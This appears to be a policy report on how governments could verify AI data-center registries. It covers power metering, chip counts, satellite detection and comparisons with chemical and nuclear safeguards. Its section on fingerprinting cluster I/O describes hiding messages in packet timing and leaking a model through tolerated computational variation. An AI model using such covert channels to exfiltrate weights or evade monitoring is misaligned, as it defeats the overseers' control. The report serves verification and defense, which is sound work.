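Suppose Malaysian officials want to check the cloud company's 20,000 H100s, and the hall has its own electricity meter that includes cooling. At about 1.2 kW each, with their share of the other computing equipment, the chips account for 24 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's figures suggest multiplying by 1.2 to 1.4 for cooling and other overhead, and by 0.6 to 0.8 because average consumption is below capacity:

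Lowest expected average: 24 × 1.2 × 0.6 ≈ 17 MW

Highest expected average: 24 × 1.4 × 0.8 ≈ 27 MW

The table compares that range with what the meter might show if the declaration were false. For the B200, a newer Nvidia chip rated at 1,000 watts, it uses an assumed 1.74 kW of IT power per chip.

| What is really in the hall | Expected average demand |
|---|---|
| 20,000 H100s, as declared | 17–27 MW |
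| 15,000 H100s | 13–20 MW |
| 5,000 H100s | 4–7 MW |
| 14,000 B200s | 18–27 MW |

The meter would show if the tenant had shipped 15,000 chips abroad. If it had shipped only 5,000, a reading of 19 MW would fit both the declared count and the true one. On these assumptions, the tenant could remove about 7,000 chips, more than a third, and the reading might still look normal. The 14,000 B200s would be even harder to detect, though they could do roughly 50 percent more computing than the declared H100s if they were as efficient as the hardware at Stargate Abilene.

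A low reading can also have an innocent explanation. Tom's Hardware notes that companies may install chips long after importing them, and that chips may draw less than their rated power when they run.

Officials could narrow the range by metering only the computing equipment, which removes the uncertainty about cooling. They could also ask the tenant to run every chip at full load for an hour. Twenty thousand H100s should then draw close to 24 MW, and 15,000 should draw about 18 MW. But a dishonest tenant could plug in electric heaters to make up the difference. Power records can reveal very large discrepancies and help officials decide which sites to inspect, but they can't replace counting the chips.

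Purchase records give a better starting point, because the seller knows which chips it delivered. Import records can confirm that the chips entered the country, though not which building they went to. Malaysia has had special rules on exporting high-performance American AI chips since July 2025, according to The Jakarta Post, so a lawful re-export from there should appear in export records. A smuggler would avoid the rules or mislabel the shipment, so the lack of a recorded export doesn't prove that the chips are still in the country.

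Confirming that a tenant has the 20,000 chips it declared requires a site visit. The chips would fill 2,500 ordinary servers, but inspectors could check a random sample. If 5 percent of the servers on the tenant's list were missing, a random check of 60 would find at least one missing server about 95 percent of the time. Inspectors should choose the servers themselves and have the chips report their serial numbers electronically, because a server case can be empty. They would also need to compare the serial numbers with those from other sites, because a tenant could borrow servers for the inspection.

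Suppose the seller's records show 20,000 chips and customs recorded 20,000 arriving, but inspectors find 15,000. The tenant may have moved the other 5,000 to another Malaysian data center, stored them or sold them abroad. No single record would show which of these happened, but officials would know to ask about 5,000 chips and could demand their serial numbers, delivery papers and new address.

### Testing what the chips were used for

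A confirmed chip count sets a limit on how much computing a site can do. At half their rated 8-bit speed, 20,000 H100s could perform about 5 × 10^25 operations in 30 days. The count does not show whether the chips did that much work, or whether they trained one model or ran thousands of small jobs. Electricity consumption shows roughly how heavily the chips were used. Job records would show more, but officials would have to get them from the company they are checking.

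Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a way to test such records using the data that enters and leaves a cluster. Their method relies on hashes, which are short digital fingerprints of data. Anyone with the data can compute its hash, but nobody can work backward from the hash to the data, and changing one character produces a different hash.

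All traffic between the cluster and the outside world would pass through a gateway device. The device would hash the contents and send only the hashes to the outside inspector, while the operator kept the full data. The operator could use a splitter in the optical fiber to check that only hashes went to the inspector. The device would also randomize or standardize details such as the timing of data packets, since an operator could otherwise use these to send hidden messages.

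Months later, the inspector could pick some hashes at random and ask the operator to send the original inputs and outputs to a secure facility, which would rerun the work and check that it gave the same hashes. The inspector would learn the result without seeing the customers' data. After enough successful checks, the inspector could be fairly confident that the declared work had taken up nearly all of the chips' time.

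The number of checks need not grow with the size of the data center. If a fraction p of the records is false and the inspector tests k of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

With 3,200 checks, an inspector would have a 96 percent chance of catching an operator that had falsified one record in a thousand.

Storage would be affordable as well. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator running 100,000 chips at full speed to answer customers would need to store about 1,260 petabytes (1.26 billion gigabytes) a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data center. The estimate is deliberately high because it assumes very wasteful data formats. A harder problem may be that the operator would have to keep its customers' conversations for as long as the inspector might ask about them.

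This is still only a design, and nobody has tested the whole system. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. The design assumes that someone is physically monitoring the building, so that no data can leave by a hidden cable or radio link. It also leaves other researchers to work out how to rerun AI work exactly, which is difficult because tiny rounding differences can change a model's output.

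Those differences leave a serious gap, because an operator could hide messages in the small variations that inspectors have to tolerate. By the paper's worst-case estimate, a fully used cluster of 200,000 chips could leak a one-terabyte model this way in under three days. The gateway also can't detect secret work whose results stay inside the building, so it is better at keeping a secretly trained model from getting out than at proving that nobody trained one. Cankaya and colleagues suggest adding similar devices to the network between the servers to capture data from the computation itself.

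### Keeping declarations honest and affordable

Finland's bill requires operators to update their entries after certain events, such as a change of owner. This spares them from refiling the same facts, but officials can't tell whether an old entry is still accurate or the operator forgot to update it. A short yearly confirmation would solve that. Replacing chips should also require an update, since the Finnish rules might not treat an upgrade that uses no extra power as a significant change.

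The penalty in the Finnish bill would do little to deter an operator from deliberately hiding a site. Failing to register would not automatically lead to a fine, so the operator could wait until the agency noticed, register by the new deadline and pay nothing. The September draft would also have allowed a conditional fine for a seriously incomplete declaration. That works for honest mistakes, but a deliberate lie should carry a penalty even if the operator corrects it after being caught.

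The government had also planned to make registration a condition of a tax refund for data centers, according to Maaseudun Tulevaisuus' *Hallitus linjasi*, but later dropped the refund.

Even heavy fines may be too small to deter smuggling. At 2025 prices, 5,000 H100s would cost about $156 million. A fine of $100,000 a day, the maximum in Senator Warner's bill for knowingly filing a false report, would total $36.5 million after a year. A cloud company would probably worry more about losing access to new chips. The United States has already blacklisted Speedmatrix's parent company, Megaspeed, and six other entities. Megaspeed says it takes US export rules extremely seriously. The case shows why officials need good records before imposing such a severe penalty.

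Malaysia's plan to charge for unused power could discourage operators from overstating their power needs in a declaration, even without a fine for lying. An operator that reserved 100 MW and used 50 would still pay for all 100.

The more detail a government asks for, the better it should be able to explain how it will use the answers. Five-year power forecasts are worth collecting because grid companies need years to build new lines, even though many forecasts will be wrong. Floor areas and job estimates are much less useful for overseeing AI. Tenants can easily provide a count of each type of chip, which gives officials far more information than the building's power alone.

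Chip serial numbers are the hardest information to handle, because inspectors need them to check a count properly, but a central list of every chip would be tedious to maintain and valuable to thieves. The tenant could keep the list itself and send the government only a hash of it after each update. If inspectors came, the tenant would give them the list, and they could check it against the latest hash to confirm that nobody had changed the list since the tenant sent that hash.

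## Whether undeclared facilities could be found

The value of a registry depends on how likely someone is to notice a missing site. Inspectors can compare a declaration with electricity meters, sales records and the servers themselves, but only if they know which building to visit. Suppose a company would gain $50 million by leaving a data center off the registry and would pay a $100 million fine if officials found out. On average, it would profit from leaving the site off if the chance of discovery were below 50%.

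The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers large-scale computing detectable. This is very likely true of a gigawatt campus, but several proposed thresholds are around 1 MW or lower, and a site of that size can look much like a supermarket from above.

### Why detection is the weak point

Koopmanschap and Barten studied this problem for international agreements, and much of their analysis also applies to a national registry. They start from the principle that governments must control all the computing capacity that someone could use to break the rules. They divide that job into three sub-problems:

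- **Preventing escape** means making sure that no monitored facility does forbidden work.
- **Preventing uncontrolled acquisition** means making sure that new chips go only to monitored facilities.
- **Detecting hidden capacity** means finding existing chips that nobody declared.

They expect governments can solve the first two. As a last resort, inspectors could cut a facility's power, and governments could halt production at the few chip factories or at the three companies that make the chips' fast memory. These fallbacks don't depend much on whether a site has 100 chips or 100,000, although watching many small sites costs more.

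Larger sites are easier to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that sites with about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, which they equate with 10 MW, are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them. Below that size, the chances of detection drop sharply. They therefore expect detection to fail first as better algorithms and chips let smaller sites do dangerous work.

That limit is already uncomfortably high. A cluster of 10,000 H100s running at half their rated speed would take about four months to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's AI safety law. A site slightly too small to find reliably could do the same in five months.

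### How Epoch AI finds large sites

Epoch AI starts its search for data centers with company announcements, news reports, social media posts and other databases. These sources may give only a city or county, so its staff then search satellite images of the area. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they found a large patch of freshly cleared land there, with buildings that matched an Amazon site they had already identified in Indiana. They also find some sites by accident. While looking into Meta's Prometheus data center in Ohio, they came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites.

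A warehouse can have the same large, flat roof as a data center, so the staff also look for cooling units, backup generators and a substation. Applications for air quality permits may also include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name.

To estimate a site's power from an image, the staff identify the type of cooling equipment, measure the fans and calculate:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

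The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-meter fans, and estimated a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow listed in a permit converts to about 212 MW. The method works only if analysts identify the equipment correctly. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

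Coverage has improved quickly. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the identified sites held 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* dates the 15 percent figure to November 2025, and Epoch AI gave it as a share of computing capacity, not of chips. By early December 2026, the estimated share had reached 46 percent.

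The rest is not necessarily hidden, since Epoch AI mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024 and prioritizes the largest sites. But it acknowledges that it misses obscure ones, and that the many sites below 100 MW could add up to a lot of computing. Koopmanschap and Barten consider sites mostly detectable at 10 MW. The two views are compatible, because a 20 MW data center might be recognizable in an image that no one has looked at.

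The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concludes that satellite images are good for following construction at a known site but "not well suited for identifying data centers from scratch". At Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, for example, the developer announced on April 21, 2025, that the steel structures were complete, but an image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations, and the steel seems to have been still nearing completion in August. In Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus 1, which had permission for 15. Officials could use such images to catch an operator that registered a site but understated its size.

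A government could also buy images of a whole region. One set covering Texas would cost around $10 million at the lowest commercial price the Federation of American Scientists gives, about $15 per square kilometer. Examining all the images would be harder than buying them, so a government would want software that could do most of the examining.

### The test behind the 10 MW figure

The 10 MW estimate is based on one such program, a classifier that the researcher Joshua Clymer released in 2025 to recognize data centers in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the classifier found every data center above 10 MW in his sample but missed all four smaller ones, of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

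Four sites are too few to tell how well the classifier detects small data centers. A classifier that finds half of them would still miss all four about 6 percent of the time. The sample also seems to have contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the classifier could start to fail only well below 10 MW.

Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how many larger sites Clymer tested, and a perfect score on a small sample proves little. A program that finds only 86 percent of large sites would still find all 20 sites in a sample of 20 about 5 percent of the time. They also don't report how often the classifier mistook other buildings for data centers, which matters because a program can find more sites by flagging more buildings. Any such test can only use sites that researchers already know about, which are likely to be the conspicuous ones.

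Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single study. They argue that the study shows detection is possible at 10 MW but doesn't establish a lower limit, since intelligence agencies or more determined researchers might find smaller sites. They also consider only technical feasibility. Legal obstacles could stop a search sooner, and the paper doesn't consider how the United States and China would check that the other was searching its own territory properly.

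### Why small sites blend in

Small sites are likely to be harder to find for physical reasons, whatever the classifier's exact limit. The most visible sign of a data center is its cooling equipment, which is less unusual at smaller sites. The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, which uses US government statistics on commercial buildings.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Other US commercial buildings with similar equipment |
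|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 3% of buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, as do 43% of larger ones |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | 3% have central chillers |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor condensers | 43% have packaged air conditioning |

A 10 MW site is much easier to spot than a 1 MW site because it has an unusual amount of cooling equipment for the size of its building. The percentages alone don't explain the difference, since both kinds of cooling equipment are fairly rare on small buildings. A 10 MW data center can fit into about 2,000 square meters, and a building that small would not normally have a row of tall cooling towers beside it. The few chillers beside a 1 MW site could just as well belong to a hotel or a hospital. A site with 100 H100s fits in a 12-meter shipping container.

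Electricity records can reveal heavy power use but not always its purpose. Data centers use a lot of power day and night, while most commercial buildings use less at night. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also use a lot around the clock, and the US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 such mines, some as large as 500 MW. A utility would notice a 10 MW customer but could not tell from the load alone what the customer was doing. A 0.1 MW site would not stand out among millions of ordinary commercial customers.

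All of this assumes that nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

### False alarms

Even a good test produces many false alarms when investigators search thousands of buildings for a few hidden ones. Pilz and Heim (2023), in *Compute at Scale*, estimated how many data centers of each size existed worldwide at that time:

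| Power capacity | Number of data centers |
|---|---|
| Above 100 MW | 110–225 |
| 10–100 MW | 225–1,100 |
| All above 0.1 MW | 10,000–30,000 |

These are 70 percent confidence intervals. The figures were probably too low even in 2023, because Pilz and Heim had little information about China or about data centers that companies run for themselves, and the industry has grown a great deal since then. Probably only a small fraction of the large sites held a sizable AI cluster.

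Suppose ten of these data centers are undeclared AI sites, and investigators have a test that recognizes nine out of ten AI sites but also wrongly flags 5 percent of other data centers. If all ten are above 10 MW and the investigators check only data centers of that size, they will find about nine, along with 16 to 66 false alarms. If the hidden sites could be as small as 0.1 MW, the investigators must check every data center in the table, and they will still find about nine but get 500 to 1,500 false alarms. Both estimates are optimistic because they assume the investigators already have a complete list of data centers.

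A registry would reduce the number of false alarms, since investigators could cross off every declared site. It would help most if it covered all large data centers, whatever their purpose. If only AI sites had to register, every bank's data center would still be a possible undeclared AI site. This is a good argument for a broad definition like Finland's, at least for a short form.

False alarms are a smaller problem for a government searching its own territory than for a foreign rival. The government can send 1,500 letters to companies for very little money, but the rival would have to request an inspection of each suspected site, and few countries would put up with even 60 requests.

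### Counting chips instead of buildings

Investigators could also count the world's AI chips and check how many are unaccounted for. Koopmanschap and Barten, citing Epoch AI's data, report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the company that owns them. Another 1.12 million belong to Chinese owners, and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million, though the total stock has grown since.

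Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates who owns AI chips from chipmakers' revenue, company statements and analysts' reports, not by tracking individual chips. For instance, it relies partly on evidence that the biggest cloud companies provided around half of Nvidia's revenue from its flagship AI chips between 2023 and 2025. The figure for China leaves out smuggled chips. The data also doesn't show where chips are located, so a company with a million chips could keep 5,000 in an undeclared building without changing any of the totals.

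Koopmanschap and Barten treat the million missing chips as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. This limit is not very useful, because a million H100s would need about 1,200 MW of IT power, nearly as much as Colossus 2, and someone would surely notice a site that large. It would be more worrying if the same chips were spread over a thousand sites of about 1 MW each.

### Which thresholds officials could enforce

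Outsiders would have a fair chance of noticing an undeclared site above the 20 MW and 50 MW thresholds in the US bills. Finland's threshold of 0.5 MW and the limit of 16 H100s in the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues are far below 10 MW, where a registry depends mostly on honest declarations, whistleblowers and records of who bought the chips.

Officials can't count on complete declarations even when nobody is hiding anything. In the EU's first reporting round, most of the data centers that should have reported did not. A national government can correct much of this by comparing its registry with grid companies' customer lists and asking the largest unlisted customers what they do. Finland could probably find most of its missing sites this way. A foreign government has no such access, so a low threshold is much harder to enforce in a treaty than in a national law.

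For a treaty, Scher and Thiergart would rely more on tracking chips than on finding secret data centers. They worry that someone could split a forbidden training run across several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each. Inspectors would then have to monitor fairly small data centers too.

Baker and colleagues suggest combining several sources. Data centers need many specialized parts besides chips, so suppliers' documents could point to a site that is missing from the registry. Investigators could then look for it in satellite images, including infrared ones, and ask to inspect it. Suppose satellite images have a 50 percent chance of revealing a particular site, electricity records 40 percent and suppliers' documents 20 percent. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one works is:

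1 − 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 76 percent

For a small site, though, all three chances fall together. It has less cooling equipment, uses less electricity and needs fewer parts.

Scher and Thiergart also expect whistleblower programs and staff interviews to be effective. These also work better for large sites, because a small one may have only a few employees. An electrician who works at an undeclared data center can't tell that it is undeclared without knowing what is in the registry. If the registry is confidential, officials could let anyone submit an address, then check it against the registry themselves. They should also protect people who report a site, and could pay them a reward if it turns out to be undeclared.

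## What chemical and nuclear declarations show

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments declare the plants that could make poison gas or its ingredients. Under nuclear safeguards, they declare their nuclear facilities and the uranium and plutonium inside them. Much of what they declare belongs to ordinary industry. Omissions are an old problem in arms control, and several governments have left secret sites off their declarations.

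### Declaring chemical plants

Many of the chemicals in chemical weapons also have peaceful uses. Phosgene killed soldiers in the First World War and is now a raw material for plastics. The treaty text, published by the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), therefore treats a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner has it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or farming, and the type and amount fit that purpose.

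The convention lists the most worrying chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little use except as weapons, such as the nerve agent sarin. Schedule 2 includes weapon ingredients with modest commercial uses, and Schedule 3 includes chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene. States also declare large plants that make other organic chemicals. UK government guidance (2016) explains that these plants matter because their equipment is versatile.

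| Chemicals | Yearly amount that requires a declaration | Yearly amount that allows routine inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 100 g for research or medicine, any amount for work on protection against chemical weapons | Every declared facility |
| Schedule 2 | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes if the chemical contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

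India's national authority for the convention, NACWC, describes the inspection thresholds as generally ten times the declaration thresholds. The ratio is exactly ten for Schedule 2 and a little lower for Schedule 3. The gap lets inspectors know about many small plants without visiting them.

A state makes its first declaration within 30 days of joining. After that, it reports on the past year by the end of March. For plants handling Schedule 2 or 3 chemicals, it also reports the plants' plans for the next year by early November. If a plant's plans change, the state must declare any additional work at least five days before it starts.

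The declaration for a Schedule 2 plant gives its address, down to the building number, and the name of the company that owns or runs it. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the declaration also covers the plant's capacity, whether it makes one chemical or many, and how much it produced, used, imported and exported, and for what purposes. A plant must file if it exceeded the threshold in any of the past three years, so one year below the threshold doesn't end the requirement.

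States have to declare less detail about less dangerous chemicals. For Schedule 3 chemicals, they report production only in broad ranges, such as 200 to 1,000 tonnes. A data center registry could similarly ask smaller sites for a range, such as 1,000 to 10,000 H100-equivalents, instead of an exact number.

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member state to set up a national authority to deal with the OPCW and to make the convention's bans part of its own criminal law. These laws must cover its citizens abroad as well as everyone on its territory. A company therefore answers to its own government, which answers to the other member states.

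### Routine visits and surprise ones

All declared Schedule 1 facilities get regular inspections and monitoring instruments. A Schedule 2 plant above the inspection threshold gets a first visit within about a year of its first declaration, and at most two a year after that. Inspectors give 48 hours' notice and can stay for up to 96 hours.

For Schedule 3 and other chemical plants, inspectors choose sites partly at random, give five days' notice and can stay for 24 hours. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site also gives a yearly limit on these inspections in each country. For a country with N declared sites, the limit is whichever is lower:

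3 + 0.05 × N, or 20

A country with 100 such sites would get at most eight inspections a year. If each site were equally likely to be chosen and inspectors never repeated a site within a year, a site with a false declaration would have about a one in three chance of being inspected within five years. In a country with 1,000 sites, the chance would be about one in ten. That may be enough to keep ordinary chemical companies careful, but AI chips could be nearly obsolete before an inspector arrived. The largest data centers would need rules more like those for Schedule 1.

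The convention's strongest tool is the challenge inspection, which any member can demand at any place in another member's territory, declared or not. The inspected state may get only 12 hours' notice before the team lands, and must bring the team to the edge of the site within 36 hours of its arrival.

The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and can do so only if three-quarters of all its members agree that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused can take part in the decision. This is a better rule than the one in the AI treaty draft by Scher and colleagues, which would let the United States or China veto an inspection of its own territory.

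Yet no state appears ever to have requested a challenge inspection. A government that asks for one has to explain its suspicion, which could reveal how its spies work. It looks foolish if inspectors find nothing, and the council can consider charging it part of the cost if it abused the process. The power to request inspections may still deter some cheating, but nobody knows how well it would work against a country determined to resist.

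### How nuclear safeguards work

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and agree to let the IAEA, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, check their nuclear material. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes how this system works and what governments might learn from it about verifying rules on AI.

A basic agreement, called a comprehensive safeguards agreement, requires a state to report every facility that holds nuclear material, apart from mines, mills and some waste sites. The state gives the IAEA the facility's design, and inspectors check that the building matches it. Operators keep accounts of the material in each part of the facility, and inspectors compare those accounts with their own measurements. The basic sum is:

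Unexplained loss = opening stock + deliveries − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 100 kg and ships 80 kg, it should have 520 kg left. If inspectors find only 511 kg, the missing 9 kg is more than the 8 kg that the IAEA treats as enough for one weapon. But a 1 percent error in weighing the closing stock could account for more than 5 kg of the difference.

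Nuclear inspectors take quick, rough measurements of many containers to catch someone who has emptied a few of them. They also measure a random sample precisely, in case someone has taken a little from each. The IAEA aims for a 90 to 95 percent chance of detecting a loss of the most sensitive material large enough to make a weapon. It also uses cameras and automatic counters between visits.

Many states have also accepted an Additional Protocol, which requires them to declare places that hold no nuclear material but could support a weapons program. These include factories that make centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium), some research sites, closed facilities and other buildings at nuclear sites. Inspectors can visit declared places at 24 hours' notice, with some limits. They can also ask to take environmental samples almost anywhere in the country. Tiny particles of uranium in these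 samples can reveal past nuclear work.

The IAEA can report a state to the UN Security Council if it can't confirm that the state is keeping its promises, even without proof that anyone is building a bomb. In practice, according to Baker, it seems to report states only when it has fairly clear evidence of a serious violation.

### How secret sites came to light

Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons program while it was under a basic safeguards agreement. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, a research center that IAEA inspectors visited regularly. The inspectors learned how large the program was only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and had to accept much more intrusive inspections. Governments responded by creating the Additional Protocol.

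In August 2002, an Iranian opposition group in exile announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear site at Natanz. IAEA inspectors first visited in February 2003 and found a large enrichment plant under construction. Iran could argue that it had not yet needed to declare the plant. Under the original version of a rule called Code 3.1, a state normally had to submit a facility's design no later than 180 days before nuclear material arrived. In 1992, after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program, the IAEA adopted a stricter version, modified Code 3.1, which requires the information as soon as a government decides to build. Iran did not accept the modified version until after the Natanz site became public.

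In September 2007, Israel bombed a building at a secret site in the Syrian desert. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that the building had "very likely" been a nuclear reactor. By then Syria had cleared the ruins, so inspectors could no longer examine the building.

Syria's chemical declaration was incomplete, so destroying everything on it did not eliminate the country's whole stockpile. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped destroy. OPCW inspectors then found gaps in the declaration through samples and interviews, and Syria amended it repeatedly. In 2017, a joint UN and OPCW investigation blamed the government for a sarin attack that April, years after Syria was supposed to have given up all its sarin.

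Inspectors have caught at least one lie by checking a country's nuclear accounts. When the IAEA first measured North Korea's plutonium, it found that the country had processed more than it had declared. But diplomacy failed, and North Korea went on to build nuclear weapons. Finding a violation is of limited use if other governments can't agree on a response.

Baker found no known attempt to divert enough material for a weapon from a facility under comprehensive safeguards. Secret weapons programs avoided those facilities. He reports that the basic safeguards agreements did not expose hidden nuclear sites in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria, partly because the negotiators had assumed that intelligence agencies would find them. The IAEA still depends heavily on tips from those agencies.

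The Additional Protocol has no known major failure, but it has hardly been tested. In Iran, inspectors used it to take samples at three suspected sites and found processed uranium particles at all of them. Baker found no other state known to have pursued nuclear weapons with a protocol in force. That might be because the protocol deters cheating, or because governments planning to cheat refuse to sign it. Ruling out cheating is slow even in countries that have signed. In 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating 60 of the 132 countries with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol for undeclared nuclear material or activities.

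This record supports a registry as a check on the sites it lists, since cheats evidently preferred building new secret facilities to stealing from inspected ones. It also suggests that the search for unregistered sites should begin when the registry does, not after the first failure.

### Applying the rules to data centers

Most features of the two systems have a possible equivalent for AI data centers, though some work much less well.

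| Treaty feature | Data center equivalent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection thresholds above declaration thresholds | A short form above about 830 H100s, with inspections above 10,000 | Better chips and algorithms make the thresholds outdated |
| Yearly declaration of plans | Planned halls and chip deliveries | Plans can change within weeks |
| Early design information | Building, power and network plans | Tenants may choose the chips later |
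| Nuclear material accounts | Chips received, removed and destroyed | The accounts don't show what the chips did |
| Declaration of centrifuge factories | Declaration of AI server factories | A server can go to almost any building |
| Environmental samples | None | Computing leaves no residue |
| Challenge inspections | Inspection of any suspected building | Governments may be reluctant to request them |

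Early design notice is one of the easiest features to copy, and Natanz shows why the deadline matters. The 180-day notice in Senator Warner's bill is much like the old Code 3.1. It would require the owner of a site built in four months, like the first Colossus, to report before work began, but a campus that takes two years could go unreported for about the first 18 months of construction. Finland's bill, which requires registration before construction, is closer to the modified rule.

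Australia has a single national authority for its nuclear, chemical and nuclear-test-ban obligations. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* argues that Australia could use this experience to build an AI equivalent, though it doesn't suggest that the existing authority should also inspect data centers. It proposes that the authority design a research program with Australia's AI Safety Institute, which has A$29.9 million over four years and no explicit mandate for verification. Countries without leading AI companies, such as Australia, have less reason to favor a domestic developer or steal a rival's methods, although China might not trust inspectors from a close American ally.

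The convention's limits on equipment are another useful precedent. A state's main Schedule 1 plant may not use reaction vessels larger than 100 liters or run its production lines continuously, which makes it hard to turn a small legal facility into a weapons factory. Scher and Thiergart describe a similar limit for AI, in which a group of 128 chips would have fast connections to one another but only a slow connection to the outside. The group could answer text questions, but it couldn't efficiently join many other groups to train a large model. They think this design would need only minor changes to existing technology. Because it would also prevent lawful large-scale training, it makes sense only for data centers meant to run models for customers.

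### Why chips are harder to check than plutonium

Chips are in one respect easier to account for than nuclear material, because they come in whole numbers and a weighing error can't hide a few of them. But a site can break a rule on training without losing any chips. Unlike a theft of plutonium, a forbidden job leaves the stock intact, and the operator can then switch to a legal job by changing the software.

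Computing also leaves nothing like the uranium particles found in Iran. Inspectors who reached an abandoned data center might find cables and cooling pipes, but they could not tell from these what had been trained there. The Lowy Institute cites early research suggesting that patterns of electricity use can help distinguish AI training from other work. Scher and Thiergart are more doubtful that such measurements would work if a government were trying to fool inspectors, unless the inspectors also had temporary access to the code.

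Inspections could also come too late. The IAEA tries to inspect often enough to discover missing material before anyone could turn it into a weapon, which usually means every one, three or twelve months. The run of 10^26 operations that would take 10,000 H100s about four months would take 100,000 of them about 12 days. Inspectors making two visits a year, the limit for a Schedule 2 plant, would often arrive too late at the smaller site and almost always at the larger one. They would need continuous monitoring at the largest sites. The IAEA has a milder form of this problem, since critics argue that modern enrichment equipment has made some of its inspection intervals too long.

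Some critics reject the comparison with arms control altogether. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US defense research group, calls it a category error to treat AI as a weapon that governments can count and limit. It sees AI as a general-purpose technology and says countries are competing for the computing power, chip factories, skilled people and energy needed to build it.

This is a good argument against assuming that fewer chips always means less danger. It is weaker against a registry, because counting facilities does not require governments to limit them. Organic chemistry is also a general-purpose industry, and the Chemical Weapons Convention requires states to declare ordinary plants without capping what they produce. However, inspectors at those plants can look for specific banned chemicals, while a data center has no equally clear sign of forbidden work.

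*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) similarly objects that nuclear inspectors use physical measurements that other experts can check against objective standards, while no comparable test can reliably detect harmful AI outcomes in advance. Inspectors can still check a registry's basic facts by counting chips and measuring electricity, but they can't use those measurements to decide whether a model is safe.

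### What verification could cost

The IAEA spent about $150 million on verification in 2022, according to Baker. At the Institute for Progress's estimate of $45,000 per H100, that would pay for a data center with about 3,300 chips. The organization preparing to verify a global nuclear test ban spent about $100 million in 2020, mainly on a network planned to have 300 sensor stations. Treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, allowed only 10 to 28 inspections a year, but inspectors had a limited number of missile bases to visit.

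Baker estimates that inspecting large AI data centers would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards or less. His estimate covers direct costs, such as inspectors and interruptions to work, but not developing secure hardware or any slowdown in the chips. He also assumes that developers couldn't get around the rules with ordinary consumer chips. If they could, inspectors would have far more places to search.

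Baker thinks that, with enough preparation, the main foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI rules would be no worse than those governments have already managed with nuclear weapons. Nearly all states agreed to disclose the locations of their civilian nuclear facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missiles were based. Disclosing the location of a commercial data center seems a smaller concession.

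He recommends that researchers develop affordable ways to check AI chips without exposing private data. He also recommends that governments start a limited inspection system early and leave room to expand it, because the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. A first registry could therefore be useful even with serious gaps, provided that officials could add powers as they discovered the gaps.

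Baker is less sure that governments will accept the political burden, since they have usually given AI risks a lower priority than nuclear weapons. Fairness could also matter. Countries without nuclear weapons worried that inspections would put their industries at a disadvantage, and the nuclear powers eased that worry by offering to accept safeguards on their own commercial plants. An AI registry would face the same complaint if the United States asked countries that rent out American chips to list their sites but did not list its own.

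### When better checks expose more secrets

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, is more worried that verification could defeat itself. He starts with the nuclear test ban talks of early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Neither figure came directly from the science. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspections offered reassurance, but they also created a chance to spy. The treaty the two sides signed that year did not cover underground tests.

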